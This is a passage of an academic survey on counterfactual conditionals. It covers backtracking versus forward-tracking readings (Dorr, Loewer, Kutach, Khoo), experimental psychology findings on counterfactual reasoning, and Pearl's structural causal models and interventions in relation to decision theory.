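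Some antecedents require changes further back in time. "If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, the United States would have no president" sounds true if everyone in the line of succession was in the city. But all the big comets are so far away that one would have had to be on a different path for weeks or even years, and astronomers would probably have seen it coming. Dorr allows that the sentence may be false. Alternatively, we could hold fixed the approximate history of the Earth and let only the comet's history vary, since there are lawful worlds where freak movements of air hide the comet from every telescope. That is a strained way to save the sentence, but Dorr is right that context can affect which facts we hold fixed. Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, go further, arguing that both sides of the debate over miracles ignore how much counterfactuals depend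 on context.

Dorr's reading is still very different from Beth's reading of the man on the roof. Beth holds fixed Smith's wish to live and supposes that there would have been a net below him. On Dorr's reading, there is still only concrete below, but some particles would always have been in slightly different places, so a few of Smith's neurons would have fired differently and he would have jumped and died. Both readings backtrack in Gallow's broad sense, and Dorr's goes back much further, but only Beth's changes anything a bystander could have seen before the jump.

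### Starting from the present

Bennett's 1984 theory also kept the laws, but it compared worlds only at the time of the antecedent. We consider the lawful worlds where the antecedent is true, pick those most like ours at that moment, and use the laws to work out what came before and after. This treats forward and backward counterfactuals alike. Elga's egg example shows the danger of this method. If we change the present slightly and run the laws backwards, we are likely to get a past in which rotten slime gradually became fresh.

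The same problem arises in statistical mechanics. Nearly all the particle arrangements that match a half-melted ice cube in warm water lead to a smaller ice cube later. But the basic laws work equally well in both directions of time, so nearly all of these arrangements also came from a smaller ice cube earlier, as if the ice had formed spontaneously in warm water. In *Time and Chance*, David Albert rules out nearly all of these absurd histories by adding a new law, the past hypothesis, according to which the universe began in a particular large-scale state of very low entropy.

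Barry Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, builds an account of counterfactuals on this idea. He combines the past hypothesis with the ordinary laws and a uniform probability distribution over the arrangements of particles that fit the low-entropy beginning. Together they give a probability P for any large-scale event given any other. "If I were to decide D at time t, the probability of B would be x" is then true when

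P(B | M(t) & D(t)) = x,

where M(t) is the large-scale state of the world at t. Loewer treats a decision as an event in the brain that is too small for M(t) to settle, but large enough to have a positive probability.

For example, suppose that at noon someone offers you a bet on a coin toss.

1. We start with M(noon), which includes the coin in her hand, the puddles outside, this morning's newspaper and the large-scale state of your brain.
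2. We add your decision to bet on heads.
3. About half of the probability that remains is on arrangements that lead to heads, so your chance of winning would be 0.5.
4. We then ask whether it rained yesterday. The puddles and the newspaper make this very likely, and they are part of M(noon) whether you bet or decline. So your decision makes practically no difference to the probability of rain.
5. The exact positions of yesterday's particles are another matter. If you in fact bet, they would have had to be different for you to decline.

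The difference between past and future comes from the traces that the past has left in the present, not from any requirement in the formula that the past stay the same. A footprint on a beach is evidence that someone walked there only if the sand was already damp and soft, and the past hypothesis plays a similar role for the universe as a whole. Loewer counts this explanation of the difference as an advantage over theories that simply stipulate the direction of time. For antecedents that are not decisions, such as a forest fire, he does tell us to look back to the latest moment at which a decision-sized change could have led to the fire. He thinks this is harmless because the asymmetry already appears for decisions.

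Loewer also says we should care about this conditional, rather than the many others we could define, because people whose expectations match these probabilities are more likely to get what they want. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, thinks that such accounts still need a theory of deliberation to explain why the relations they identify matter to us.

Loewer's account has a strange consequence because it relies on present traces. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no large-scale trace. The probability that it existed, given M(t), is tiny whatever you decide, so if you had raised your left hand instead of your right, there would probably never have been an Atlantis. Loewer finds this odd but not worrying, since raising your hand wouldn't change the probability. Dorr avoids the result by holding fixed the approximate course of history as well as the present. That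 seems a better account of what we mean, but it assumes a distinction between past and future that Loewer hoped to explain.

### Influence over the past

Gallow objects that we seem to have no causal influence over the initial conditions of the universe, so it seems wrong to say that they would have been different if we had chosen differently. Dorr replies that one event can depend counterfactually on another without being caused by it. Lewis can't easily object to this, because he already accepts that the last moments before a choice depend on the choice. If that isn't backward causation, it is hard to see why a mostly microscopic dependence that reaches further back would be.

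Loewer adds that control requires more than dependence. To control something by deciding, you also need some reason to believe that it goes along with your decision. If you had declined the bet, some particles in the year 1500 would have been elsewhere, but you have no idea which ones or where, so you couldn't have declined in order to move them.

One exception is a fact that describes a past state by what it leads to, for instance that it was "a state that, given the laws, results in my declining". You know that such a fact would be different if you chose differently, and Ahmed's bets on the past rely on this.

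Kutach (2010), in *The Asymmetry of Influence*, accepts that we may influence the past but argues that we can never use this influence to get what we want. Some of it is too weak, like your gravitational pull on Jupiter. Some is too chaotic, like a butterfly's effect on the next decade's weather, and some follows no pattern we could discover. In *Backtracking Influence* (2010), he suggests testing this by randomly telling some people to try to have chewed gum yesterday and others to try not to have. The proportion who did chew gum should be almost the same in both groups.

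Influence that runs back in time and then forward again might seem more useful. Suppose a school's fire alarm frightens a student and also brings a fire engine. If the student's fright makes it more likely that the alarm went off, does it also, through the alarm, make it more likely that a fire engine will come?

Kutach proves that the detour makes no difference to the probabilities. The laws of physics connect a fright to other events only as part of a complete state of the world at a time, or at least of a large enough region. So we start with a complete state that includes the frightened student and the fire engine, wherever it is at that moment. We run the laws back to the alarm and then forward to the engine's arrival. On the way forward we return to the state we started with, so the probability that the engine arrives is the same as if we had gone straight forward. The same holds if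 we start with a bored student instead, so the fright makes the same difference to that probability by either route.

The proof assumes that influence can't skip over intermediate times or go around them through a wormhole, and that a complete state contains everything from its past that matters for its future. It also assumes that what happens in one place doesn't fix the probability of what happens elsewhere at the same time. Kutach thinks these assumptions hold in classical mechanics, relativity and ordinary quantum mechanics. But the proof doesn't determine which states to compare. Kutach replaces the frightened student with a bored one and keeps everything else at that moment the same. If we also moved the engine back to the station, because the alarm usually isn't ringing when students are bored, we would get a different answer without any detour.

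### When the forecast is already in the box

In Newcomb's problem, the forecast and the contents of the opaque box are large-scale facts by the time you choose. Dorr holds them fixed as part of approximate history, and Loewer counts the contents of the box as part of the macrostate M(t), even though you can't see them. Suppose you take both boxes and the opaque one is empty. If you had taken only the opaque box, some particles would always have been in slightly different places, but the predictor would still have expected you to take both, and you would have got nothing. Dorr therefore agrees with Lewis that you should take both boxes, but his account doesn't require a miracle.

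The argument requires that the predictor could have been wrong without any law being broken. Suppose instead that her scanner detects the microscopic differences that settle your choice, so that the laws and the way the scanner works guarantee a correct forecast. Then no world that obeys the laws has the same working scanner and the same forecast but a different choice. As with the comet, we have to change some large-scale fact. If we keep the scanner and change the forecast, you would have found the million by taking one box. If we keep the forecast, the scanner would have had to be different. Loewer's formula gives no answer, because M(t) already rules out one of the choices and we can't condition on something with probability zero. The view therefore supports taking both boxes against a very reliable predictor, but it doesn't settle what to do against one whom the laws make infallible.

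Dorr accepts that large-scale facts elsewhere can depend on a choice in at least one unusual case. Suppose the universe began perfectly mirror-symmetric and the laws keep it that way. Dorr is inclined to hold the initial symmetry fixed along with the laws, because it is a simple fact. On that assumption, if you had raised your hand, your mirror counterpart would have raised theirs, though neither of you would have caused the other's action. Anyone in that universe who uses Gibbard and Harper's formula to work out the value of an act has to include what the counterpart would do.

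## Letting context decide, and what experiments show

Lewis and Dorr disagree about miracles, but both mainly want to explain the forward-tracking reading. Khoo looks for one meaning that yields both readings, with the conversation deciding which of them we hear. He starts from three observations:

- A sentence like "If Smith had jumped, he would have died" can have either reading.
- People hear the forward-tracking reading by default.
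- A backward counterfactual often makes the backtracking reading available for the next sentence with the same antecedent. Beth says that there would already have been a net before she says that Smith would have lived.

The classic examples of backtracking all follow Beth's pattern. The speaker lists some facts, says how the past would have been different, and only then says what would have followed. Khoo knows of no earlier theory that predicts all three observations.

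### Re-ranking Lewis's criteria

Lewis set backtracking aside, so he never meant his ranking of criteria to produce Beth's reading, but a second ranking might. Khoo tries one that puts approximate similarity above avoiding small miracles. He says the closest worlds where Smith jumps would then obey all the actual laws, so under determinism their whole history would differ from ours. Some of these worlds would have a net, but in others Smith would have grown up depressed and jumped because he wanted to die. Khoo concludes this is far too much backtracking.

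His argument needs a correction. In the ranking he describes, perfect match with actual history still comes above both of the criteria he swaps, so a world with one small miracle just before the jump would still rank above a lawful world. The swap instead favours a world where Smith jumps without a net and a second small miracle saves him on the way down, because life then goes on much as it actually did.

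We get lawful worlds only if we rank avoiding small miracles above perfect match. Even then, if Dorr is right, some lawful worlds match actual history on the large scale until moments before the jump, and in those worlds there is bare concrete below. So Khoo is right that these rankings don't yield a net in Beth's case, though not quite for the reason he gives.

Jonathan Schaffer suggested to Khoo that Lewis could add a criterion, ranked above the others, that we keep whatever facts the context treats as untouchable. Khoo finds this promising but asks why the missing net should be untouchable at the start of the conversation, since we also know that Smith is rational and wants to live, and we can't keep all of these facts if he jumps. A defender of Lewis would also have to explain why Beth's remark about a net is enough to change which facts we keep.

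### A movable starting point

Khoo takes a hint from grammar. We can say "if you had entered tomorrow, you would have missed it", although "had" doesn't normally go with "tomorrow". He thinks the extra past tense takes us back to an earlier moment, when things could still have gone in ways that are no longer possible. This moment is the counterfactual time. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in every world that makes the antecedent true and meets three constraints:

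1. **History.** The world matches the actual world exactly up to the counterfactual time.
2. **Causal.** If one thing is actually causally sufficient for another, and both concern times after the counterfactual time, the world doesn't contain the first without the second.
3. **Hindsight.** The world keeps every salient actual fact about later times that is compatible with the antecedent and the other two constraints, provided the fact would have come about in the same way as it actually did.

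In symbols, let H(w, t) be the set of worlds that match the actual world w up to time t, and let S(w, t) be the set of causal connections that lie wholly after t. The antecedent A and the first two constraints leave the worlds in

A ∩ H(w, t) ∩ ⋂S(w, t),

and hindsight narrows this set further.

Holding the laws of nature fixed would bring back the determinism puzzle, so Khoo uses a weaker causal constraint that leaves out connections running from before the counterfactual time to after it. Smith's wish to live can therefore fail to stop him from jumping, although a fall onto concrete will still kill him. Lewis hoped to explain causation with his theory, but Khoo can't do so with his own because he leaves causal sufficiency undefined.

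The hindsight constraint is there because the other two allow too much to change. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) describes a firing squad in which Anne blows a whistle, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. Either shot alone would have killed him. On the forward-tracking reading, Dan would still have died if Bob had not shot, because Chuck would have shot him.

Suppose the counterfactual time falls just after the whistle. The history constraint keeps the whistle, but the causal constraint doesn't guarantee that Chuck responds to it, because the whistle came too early. We can't yet determine whether Dan dies. Hindsight solves this by keeping Chuck's shot, since he actually shot because Anne blew the whistle and could still have shot for that reason.

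The same constraint explains a well-known pair of judgments about a bet. Joe presses a button that starts an indeterministic coin toss, and as he presses it, Sue bets on heads. The coin lands tails, so she loses. It seems true that if Sue had bet on tails, she would have won. But it doesn't seem true that if Sue had pressed the button instead of Joe, the coin would have landed tails.

Nothing before the toss determines the result, so earlier history can't explain the difference. When we imagine Sue making a different bet, Joe still presses the button and still causes the result, so we assume the coin still lands tails. When we imagine Sue pressing the button, any result would have a different cause, and the coin could have landed either way. We can therefore hold the result of a chance event fixed in hindsight, but before the toss Sue has no result yet and can only weigh her bets by the odds.

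### How the time gets set

One of two default conditions on the counterfactual time is that it must be early enough for the antecedent still to be possible. Otherwise there would be no worlds to check, and the sentence would be trivially true. People avoid trivially true claims elsewhere too. For example, "Every living Civil War veteran attended last night's gala" sounds odd because there are no living Civil War veterans.

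The time must also be early enough that history and the antecedent don't yet settle whether the consequent is true. Without this condition, Beth's "there would already have been a net" would be false just because there wasn't one. Khoo thinks a later theory of Bennett's has this problem because it always uses the latest time at which the antecedent is still possible.

Many times usually meet both conditions, and Khoo argues that we prefer late ones. A counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds in every world in a set, so it is generally more likely to be true when the set is smaller. Later times give smaller sets because fewer histories remain possible as time passes. We assume that speakers are trying to tell the truth, so we choose a late time unless we have a reason not to. This keeps most of the past as it was, which gives the forward-tracking reading.

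This has an awkward consequence for "might". "Smith might have lived" seems to be true if he lives in at least one world in the set, so it is more likely to be true when the set is larger. By the same reasoning, we should prefer an early time and hear it as backtracking. Khoo accepts this for some "might" sentences and says that others only express uncertainty about what would have happened. He reports that if Beth said Smith might have lived, he would wonder why she thought so instead of dismissing it as false. He admits this evidence is inconclusive.

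Hearers don't give up a default interpretation just because it makes the speaker wrong. "Ben has had breakfast" normally means he has had it today. If Sue says this and you know Ben has eaten nothing since midnight, you conclude that she is mistaken, not that she meant yesterday. Similarly, if someone says out of the blue that Smith would have lived, we think they are wrong.

Beth gives us more context, because her remark about the net makes sense only if we choose an earlier time, before it was settled that there was no net. When she goes on to say that Smith would have lived, we assume that she is still talking about the same possibilities, so we keep the earlier time. Similarly, when one person says that all the beer is in the fridge and another replies that most of it is cold, we take them both to mean the beer for tonight's party.

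### The roof at two times

Suppose first that the counterfactual time is just before Smith would jump. In every world in the set, he is by then rational, wants to live and believes that a jump would kill him, and there is no net. He jumps anyway, because the causal constraint doesn't cover the link between his earlier state of mind and the jump. Hindsight keeps the concrete bare for the next few seconds, as long as the missing net is salient. A fall onto bare concrete is enough to kill him, so he dies.

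If we move the time back to before any of these facts was settled, hindsight could bring back each of them if it were salient, but not all of them together. A rational man who wants to live and can see that there is no net won't jump, so no worlds where Smith jumps would be left. Beth has mentioned that Smith was rational, wanted to live and could see below him, but not that the net was missing. We therefore keep the facts she mentioned and let the net vary. If such a man jumps, he can't believe that the jump will kill him, so there must be a net and he lives.

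If Beth had instead said that Smith was rational and could see there was no net, she could have concluded that he would have wanted to die. Khoo has no general account of what makes a fact salient, although he plausibly says that asserting it is enough. The theory does make predictions, even though a critic could complain that it gives Beth's answer only after we have decided which facts to keep. For example, it correctly predicts that "There was nothing below Smith, so if he had jumped, there would have been a net" sounds bad.

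Backtracking comes in degrees because the counterfactual time can move by any amount. Khoo imagines two people discussing a party that Smith missed. One says Smith would have had fun because his friends were there. The other replies that Smith would have gone only if Sue had, that Sue would have gone only to an 80s party, and that Smith hates those. The first speaker answers that Smith would have known the theme, so if he had gone, he wouldn't have hated 80s parties, and he would have had fun. The first and last claims use the same words, but the last one involves a much larger change to the past.

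This also affects what we count as a disagreement. Suppose someone wrongly believes there was a net, and so says Smith would have lived. She should take it back when she learns there wasn't one. Beth knew all along that there was no net and has nothing to take back. Khoo leaves open whether Beth and her friend are asserting compatible propositions, but he thinks examples like this favour the view that they are.

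Khoo's theory also has a curious consequence for miracles. Suppose a dam bursts and kills people in their cars on a low road. It seems true that if there had been no cars on the road just then, nobody would have died, but false that the cars would have suddenly vanished. On Khoo's theory, the claim about vanishing concerns a slightly earlier time, when the cars were still there, so we have to start from before that time to evaluate it. If we start there, the cars would never have been on the road. More generally, if determinism is true, many ordinary counterfactuals concern worlds where some actual causal connection fails. But when we try to say that it would have failed, the counterfactual time moves back and the sentence comes out false. This might be part of why Lewis's miracles seem hard to believe in.

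### What people say when asked

Psychologists have mostly tested these questions with simple causal systems like the firing squad. Would Dan still have died if Bob had not shot? Judea Pearl's approach changes Bob's action without changing its causes, so Anne still blows the whistle, Chuck still shoots, and Dan still dies. On Eric Hiddleston's rival approach, the causal laws have to hold in the imagined world, so if Bob didn't shoot, then Anne didn't blow the whistle, Chuck didn't shoot either, and Dan lived.

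Early results conflicted. Steven Sloman and David Lagnado (2005) told participants that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D had occurred. Gerstenberg and colleagues report that 80 percent said D would still have occurred without B and 79 percent said the same of A, answers that fit Pearl's approach.

Lance Rips (2010) found a lot of backtracking in people's answers to questions about imaginary machines, but no consistent pattern. In one machine, A and B had to operate together to make C operate. Rips asked whether A would have operated if C had not. *Backwards counterfactuals and the closest possible world* (Grosu, Le and Ganea, 2025) reports that about half the participants said yes. Hiddleston's theory predicts "no", because either A or B could have been the part that didn't operate, so it isn't true that A would have.

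Rips and Brian Edwards (2013) then used machines with the same structure as the firing squad. When the causal links always worked and the question was what would have happened if B "had not operated", almost everyone said that neither A nor D would have operated. People backtracked less when the links usually, but not always, worked, or when the question used "had failed" instead. "Failed" suggests a fault in B itself, which gives people less reason to look for an earlier cause.

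Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that the order of questions also differed between the studies. Sloman and Lagnado always asked about D before A. Rips and Edwards let participants choose the order, and participants usually worked from left to right in the diagram, starting with A. Gerstenberg's team first repeated the Rips and Edwards experiment with 40 people online, each answering 72 questions. The average answers correlated at 0.92 with the original ones. When people imagined B off in a machine that needed both B and C to make D operate, 24 gave the backtracking pattern of answers and 8 gave Pearl's.

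They then recruited 320 people and gave each one machine and one fixed order of questions. They scored "would have operated" as 1, "might have" as 0 and "would not have" as −1.

| | Asked about A first | Asked about D first |
|---|---|---|
| Either B or C is enough for D, and all parts are on. Would D have operated if B had not? | 0 | 0.5 |
| D needs both B and C, and all parts are off. Would D have operated if B had? | 0 | −0.58 |
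| People whose answers fit Hiddleston's theory | 36 of 160 | 15 of 160 |
| People whose answers fit Pearl's theory | 42 of 160 | 68 of 160 |

In both machines shown, asking about D first moved the average towards the forward-tracking answer. Khoo cites the experiment as confirming that forward-tracking is the default and that backward counterfactuals encourage backtracking. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first. About half the participants gave a set of answers that neither theory predicted, and most people in the earlier replication had backtracked. An average of 0 also doesn't mean that people settled on the backtracking reading, since it could come from equal numbers saying yes and no.

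### Carrying one answer into the next

Gerstenberg and colleagues suggested that people consider only part of the system at a time. Someone who has said that D would still have operated needs C to explain it, and may work back to A only when asked. Navarre, Quillien and colleagues (2026) modeled a related idea mathematically in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*. In their model, a person remembers each answer with some probability and, if they remember it, treats it as a fact about the imagined world when answering the next question.

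For example, someone who says that Anne wouldn't have blown the whistle then reasons from that answer that Chuck probably wouldn't have shot and Dan would probably have lived. Someone who first says that Dan would still have died has evidence that Anne did blow the whistle. The best explanation for Bob's not shooting is then that he ignored her.

Navarre and colleagues fitted four models to the 2013 answers, with and without backtracking and with and without memory for earlier answers. They tested each model on conditions that they had left out when fitting it. Lower scores are better:

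| Model | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Backtracking, with memory | 64.6 |
| Pearl's approach, with memory | 72.2 |
| Backtracking, without memory | 75.4 |
| Pearl's approach, without memory | 77.2 |
| Random guessing | 83.2 |

In the best model, people carried forward each earlier answer about two-thirds of the time and always backtracked, even when they seemed not to. Someone who says that Anne would still have blown the whistle is, in this model, backtracking to a hidden cause, such as Bob's decision to ignore her. The readings then differ in which earlier event people change, much as in the dispute over Smith, where Beth changes the net and her opponents change a few neurons.

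The model has ten adjustable parameters and the data come from one experiment, so it is too early to conclude that everyone always backtracks. The benefit of including memory is clearer, since it improved both approaches. This benefit also fits Khoo's idea that we keep talking about the same possibilities from one sentence to the next. But Navarre and colleagues point out that people might reuse their answers to save effort rather than to keep a conversation coherent.

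### When people bother to look back

Han, Jiménez-Leal and Sloman (2014), in *Conditions for Backtracking with Counterfactual Conditionals*, proposed that people backtrack if and only if they need to backtrack to make a counterfactual true. Suppose John is at a birthday party, and Abby says, "If John weren't drinking alcohol, then he wouldn't have brought a gift." Drinking doesn't cause people to bring gifts, so her remark makes sense only if she is imagining that John isn't at the party. But "If John weren't drinking alcohol, then he wouldn't act wildly" makes sense even if he is still at the party.

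They gave 128 people seven such pairs and asked whether the speaker wanted the listener to assume that the common cause was absent. People said yes 39 percent of the time for sentences like the one about the gift and 30 percent of the time for sentences like the one about acting wildly. The difference was in the direction they predicted, but most answers were "no" even when the sentence seemed to require backtracking.

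A second experiment used a machine and found a larger difference. All the machine's parts were off, and 73 students had to accept that if B were operating, C would be too. When A was the common cause of B and C, 68 percent said A would be operating, compared with only 36 percent when B could also cause C directly. Needing an explanation seems to encourage backtracking, but these results are too mixed to support the "if and only if" claim.

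Grosu and colleagues asked which changes people make when they backtrack. They showed people a box that lights up when the right blocks are on it, then asked them to choose between two pictures of how things might have been. Both pictures showed the changes needed to make the antecedent true, but one also showed an extra change. When reasoning forward, the 36 people in the analysis chose the picture without the extra change 96.3 percent of the time.

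Suppose the light needs both a purple block and a green block, and both are on the box. If the light had been off, would the green block still have been there, or would both blocks have been gone? When people reasoned backward like this, they chose between such answers at the level of chance. But when the other block had no effect on the light, they said it would have stayed as it was. So people seem to have a clear idea of the closest world when they reason forward, but a much less clear idea when an effect has several possible explanations.

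Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp argue that much of this variety comes from two ways of interpreting an antecedent. Suppose that cooking bacon set off the smoke alarm. Imagining that we had simply found the alarm silent gives us reason to think that nobody cooked bacon, but imagining that someone had disabled it does not. Their model covers both interpretations, and they used it to account for the results of Sloman and Lagnado and of Rips. In their own 2015 experiments, Lucas and Kemp used unfamiliar causes by asking about hormones in mice.

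Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, tested Lucas and Kemp's model against several others, again using questions about mice. They taught 47 students that hormone A usually causes B, and that B and C can each cause D. The students then considered particular mice and judged, for instance, how likely A would have been "if hormone B had been observed to be absent instead of present", a wording that invites backtracking. Lucas and Kemp's model did about as well as a new one in which people imagine a limited number of alternatives, and one of these two fitted best for about 70 percent of the students. No model predicted the full range of answers.

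### From usage to choice

In these experiments, ordinary people backtrack, and they do so more when the causal links are reliable or the question draws attention to earlier causes. This makes it hard to dismiss backtracking as something philosophers trick people into doing. Forward-tracking may still be easier in many cases, because people tend to imagine events in the order they would happen.

But the experiments don't show that counterfactuals have two meanings. Khoo's single-meaning account could explain why the order of questions matters, and so could a model in which everyone backtracks, but to different causes. Different wordings may also lead people to suppose different things. If "B had failed" and "B had not operated" describe different situations, two groups can give opposite answers and both be right. Some answers may also be mistakes.

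A decision theorist asks instead which counterfactuals should guide a choice. Suppose someone facing Newcomb's problem applies Gibbard and Harper's formula using whatever reading of the counterfactuals comes naturally. She may well backtrack and favour taking one box if she first asks what the predictor would have foreseen, but she is more likely to hold the contents of the box fixed and favour taking both if she first asks how much money she would get. The boxes and her beliefs about the predictor are the same in both cases, so she needs a reason for choosing a reading other than the order in which she asked the questions.

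On Khoo's account, we choose a late counterfactual time by default because it makes a speaker more likely to have said something true. This doesn't give someone deciding what to do a reason to choose a late time, because she isn't trying to interpret a speaker.

The participants in these experiments were also judging machines, mice and other people, usually after the events had happened. They weren't using their answers to make choices of their own. If most people backtrack when they think about their own options, this might help explain why many would take one box. Defenders of CDT could accept that explanation and still say those people are choosing badly.

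## Counterfactuals as interventions in a causal model

Lewis, Dorr and Khoo all compare whole possible worlds. The computer scientist Judea Pearl starts instead from a short list of what depends on what. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, asks how people who know little about Oswald, Kennedy and 1960s Texas can agree so quickly that nobody else would have killed Kennedy if Oswald hadn't. He thinks they have similar models of these dependencies, and that they evaluate a counterfactual by making one small change to the model and working out the results. This is the approach the psychologists tested with questions about firing squads and machines.

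### Variables, equations and arrows

A structural causal model has three parts: a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model, a set V of variables that the model explains, and a set of equations, one for each variable in V. Each equation has the form

Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Vᵢ within V, often called its parents, and Uᵢ for the background variables that also affect it. The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the other way round.

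In the firing squad, let A be 1 if Anne blows the whistle and 0 if she doesn't. Let B, C and D record in the same way whether Bob shoots, Chuck shoots and Dan dies. The equations are

A := U_A, B := A, C := A, D := max(B, C).

The last equation makes D equal 1 if at least one of the two men shoots. To draw the model's graph, we put an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. The arrows therefore run from A to B and C, and from B and C to D. A variable's descendants are the variables we can reach from it by following the arrows.

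If the arrows never form a loop, the values of the background variables determine the values of all the other variables. The model is like a deterministic world, with the background variables as its initial conditions and the equations as its laws. If we are unsure of the background values, we can assign probabilities to them and use the equations to calculate probabilities for the other variables.

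### Setting a variable

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. To find out what would have happened if Bob had not shot, we replace B := A with B := 0, written do(B = 0), and leave the other equations alone. This gives the forward-tracking answer that Dan still dies. In general, "Y would have been y if X had been x" is true for background values u if solving the changed equations with u gives Y = y.

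Usually we have observed some of the variables in V and have to infer the background values. Pearl's procedure therefore has three steps:

1. Abduction: use the observations to update the probabilities of the background values.
2. Action: replace the equation for the antecedent's variable with the supposed value.
3. Prediction: solve the changed equations using the updated background values.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* works through an example with three equations:

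X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y, Z := X + Y + U_Z.

Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and ask what would have happened if Y had been 3. The observations give U_X = 1, U_Y = 2 − 1 = 1 and U_Z = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. We then replace the equation for Y with Y := 3. This leaves X at 1 and changes Z to 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

In the abduction step, we reason from effects to causes, but only from what actually happened. We use the actual value Y = 2 to learn about U_Y, and we infer nothing about earlier causes from the supposed value Y = 3. If we did, we would be backtracking, and Z could take a different value.

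Conditioning on Y = 3 gives yet another answer. Suppose each background variable is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and we learn that Y is 3 in a case we know nothing else about. A high value of Y is evidence that X was high too, so we should expect X to be about 1.5.

| | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| We observed (1, 2, 2) and ask what would have happened had Y been 3 | 1 | 3 |
| We know nothing about the case and set Y to 3 | 0 on average | 3 on average |
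| We know nothing about the case and observe that Y is 3 | 1.5 on average | 4.5 on average |

X stays the same in the first row because it isn't a descendant of Y. An intervention on Y changes only Y's equation and leaves the background values as they were. Any variable that isn't a descendant of Y therefore has the same equation and inputs as before, and so the same value. Z can change because its equation includes Y.

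The arrows in the model, not the order of events in time, therefore determine the direction of these counterfactuals. Niamh, the time traveller, has a bruise in 1970 that comes from banging her knee at a later date. The bruise is a descendant of the bang, so it disappears if we suppose that she never banged her knee. Gallow counts Pearl's theory among those that hold fixed whatever the antecedent does not causally influence.

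The modeler has to supply the arrows, and observation alone may not determine which arrows are correct. If we substitute the equation for Y into the one for Z, we get Z := 2X + U_Y + U_Z. It always gives the same value of Z as the old equation, so the two models predict the same observations. But Y does not appear in it, so setting Y to 3 would leave Z at 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a pair of models like this to explain what makes an equation causal. The models differ only in what they imply about interventions, and the correct model is the one that accurately predicts the effects of interventions.

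### An operation in place of a ranking

Pearl's main argument for his theory is that it replaces a judgement of overall similarity with an explicit operation. Lewis needed four ranked criteria to conclude that if Nixon had pressed the button, the missiles would have flown. In Pearl's model, one equation determines whether Nixon presses the button, and another determines whether the signal gets through the wire. To suppose that he pressed it, we change only the first equation, so the wire still works and the missiles fly. A fault in the wire would be a further change that the antecedent doesn't require.

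The theory also explains some cases that troubled Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* describes a man, Jones, who always wears his hat when it rains and otherwise decides at random. Today it is raining, so he is wearing his hat, and it sounds false that he would have been wearing it if it hadn't been raining. But when Sue bets on heads in a coin toss and loses, it sounds true that she would have won if she had bet on tails. We hold fixed how the coin landed but not whether Jones wore his hat, and Lewis admitted that he didn't know why we treat such cases differently.

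In a causal model, the result of the toss isn't a descendant of Sue's bet, so it stays the same when we change her bet. Whether Jones wears his hat is a descendant of the weather. The rain made him wear it, so we can't infer from seeing him in it what he would have decided at random. If the weather had been dry, he might or might not have worn it.

The philosopher James Woodward has a different argument, based on what counterfactuals are for. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern, 2016), Woodward thinks that Lewis's criteria sometimes give the wrong answer and are often too unclear to give a definite one, and that it is a mystery why anyone would or should use them. Interventions have an obvious use, because they describe what a good experiment does.

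For example, low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. If we see a low reading, we should expect a storm. But if we move the needle ourselves, a storm is no more likely than before. For Woodward, something counts as an intervention on X, for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y, if it meets four conditions:

- It alone determines the value of X.
- It doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
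- It isn't itself the effect of something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were.

Someone who moves the needle based on a pressure gauge reading breaks the third condition. A doctor who gives patients a drug breaks the second condition if they recover because they expect to. Both are common flaws in experiments. The conditions don't require a human to intervene, so a natural event can also be an intervention.

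Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Backtracking would make this test give wrong answers. For example, we might reason that if the barometer reading had been low, the pressure would have been low and there would have been a storm. The barometer would then seem to cause storms.

Stern gives an example closer to decision theory. The American football coach Pete Carroll lost a Super Bowl after calling a pass on his team's last attacking play. He may wonder how the game would have gone if he had called a run, since he could face a similar choice again. He wants to hold the circumstances fixed and compare the effects of the two calls. It wouldn't help him to know what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run.

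Pearl's decision rule has the same form as Gibbard and Harper's, but it weights each outcome y by P(Yₓ = y), the probability that the outcome would be y under do(X = x). He identifies this rule with CDT and says there is no need to consider EDT. Carroll's case supports the rule as long as the circumstances of a choice are independent of what one chooses. This independence is harder to assume when there is a predictor. It is a further question whether choosing an act cuts it off from its causes, as an intervention does.

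### Interventions and miracles

In *Causal, Casual and Curious*, Pearl equates his "mini-surgery" with Lewis's little miracle. Both theories keep the earlier facts, make the antecedent true by a local exception to the usual rules, and then let everything proceed as normal. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* groups Pearl with Lewis on the determinism puzzle because both change the laws and keep the background conditions.

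But an intervention need not break a law of nature. If Bob's rifle had jammed, the equation B := A would have failed without any miracle. The equations in a model describe only how things normally work within it, and something outside the model can interfere. If determinism is true, though, the rifle would have jammed only if something else had been different, and we can ask whether that would have taken a miracle or a different past. Pearl's theory doesn't answer this question, but in practice we can use the theory without answering it. He accepts that the method needs something outside the model. If we put the whole universe in the model, he writes, "causality disappears because interventions disappear".

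An intervention also leaves out the events that would have led up to the change. To suppose that someone struck a match, Lewis had to say how long beforehand history should change. In a causal model, we just set the variable for striking to 1. This is convenient, but the earlier events can matter. To reason correctly about what would have happened if Kennedy had campaigned in 1964, we have to include his survival in the model and suppose that as well.

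The largest difference is that Pearl and Woodward take for granted the causal facts that Lewis hoped to explain. The *Causation and Manipulability* entry argues that this circularity is harmless. To test whether X causes Y, we have to know how the intervention affects X and whether it could reach Y by another route, but we don't already have to know whether X causes Y. That seems right, since people learn about causes from experiments. But because the theory assumes causal facts, it can't explain why causes usually come before their effects.

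### Flashes, bangs and the word "or"

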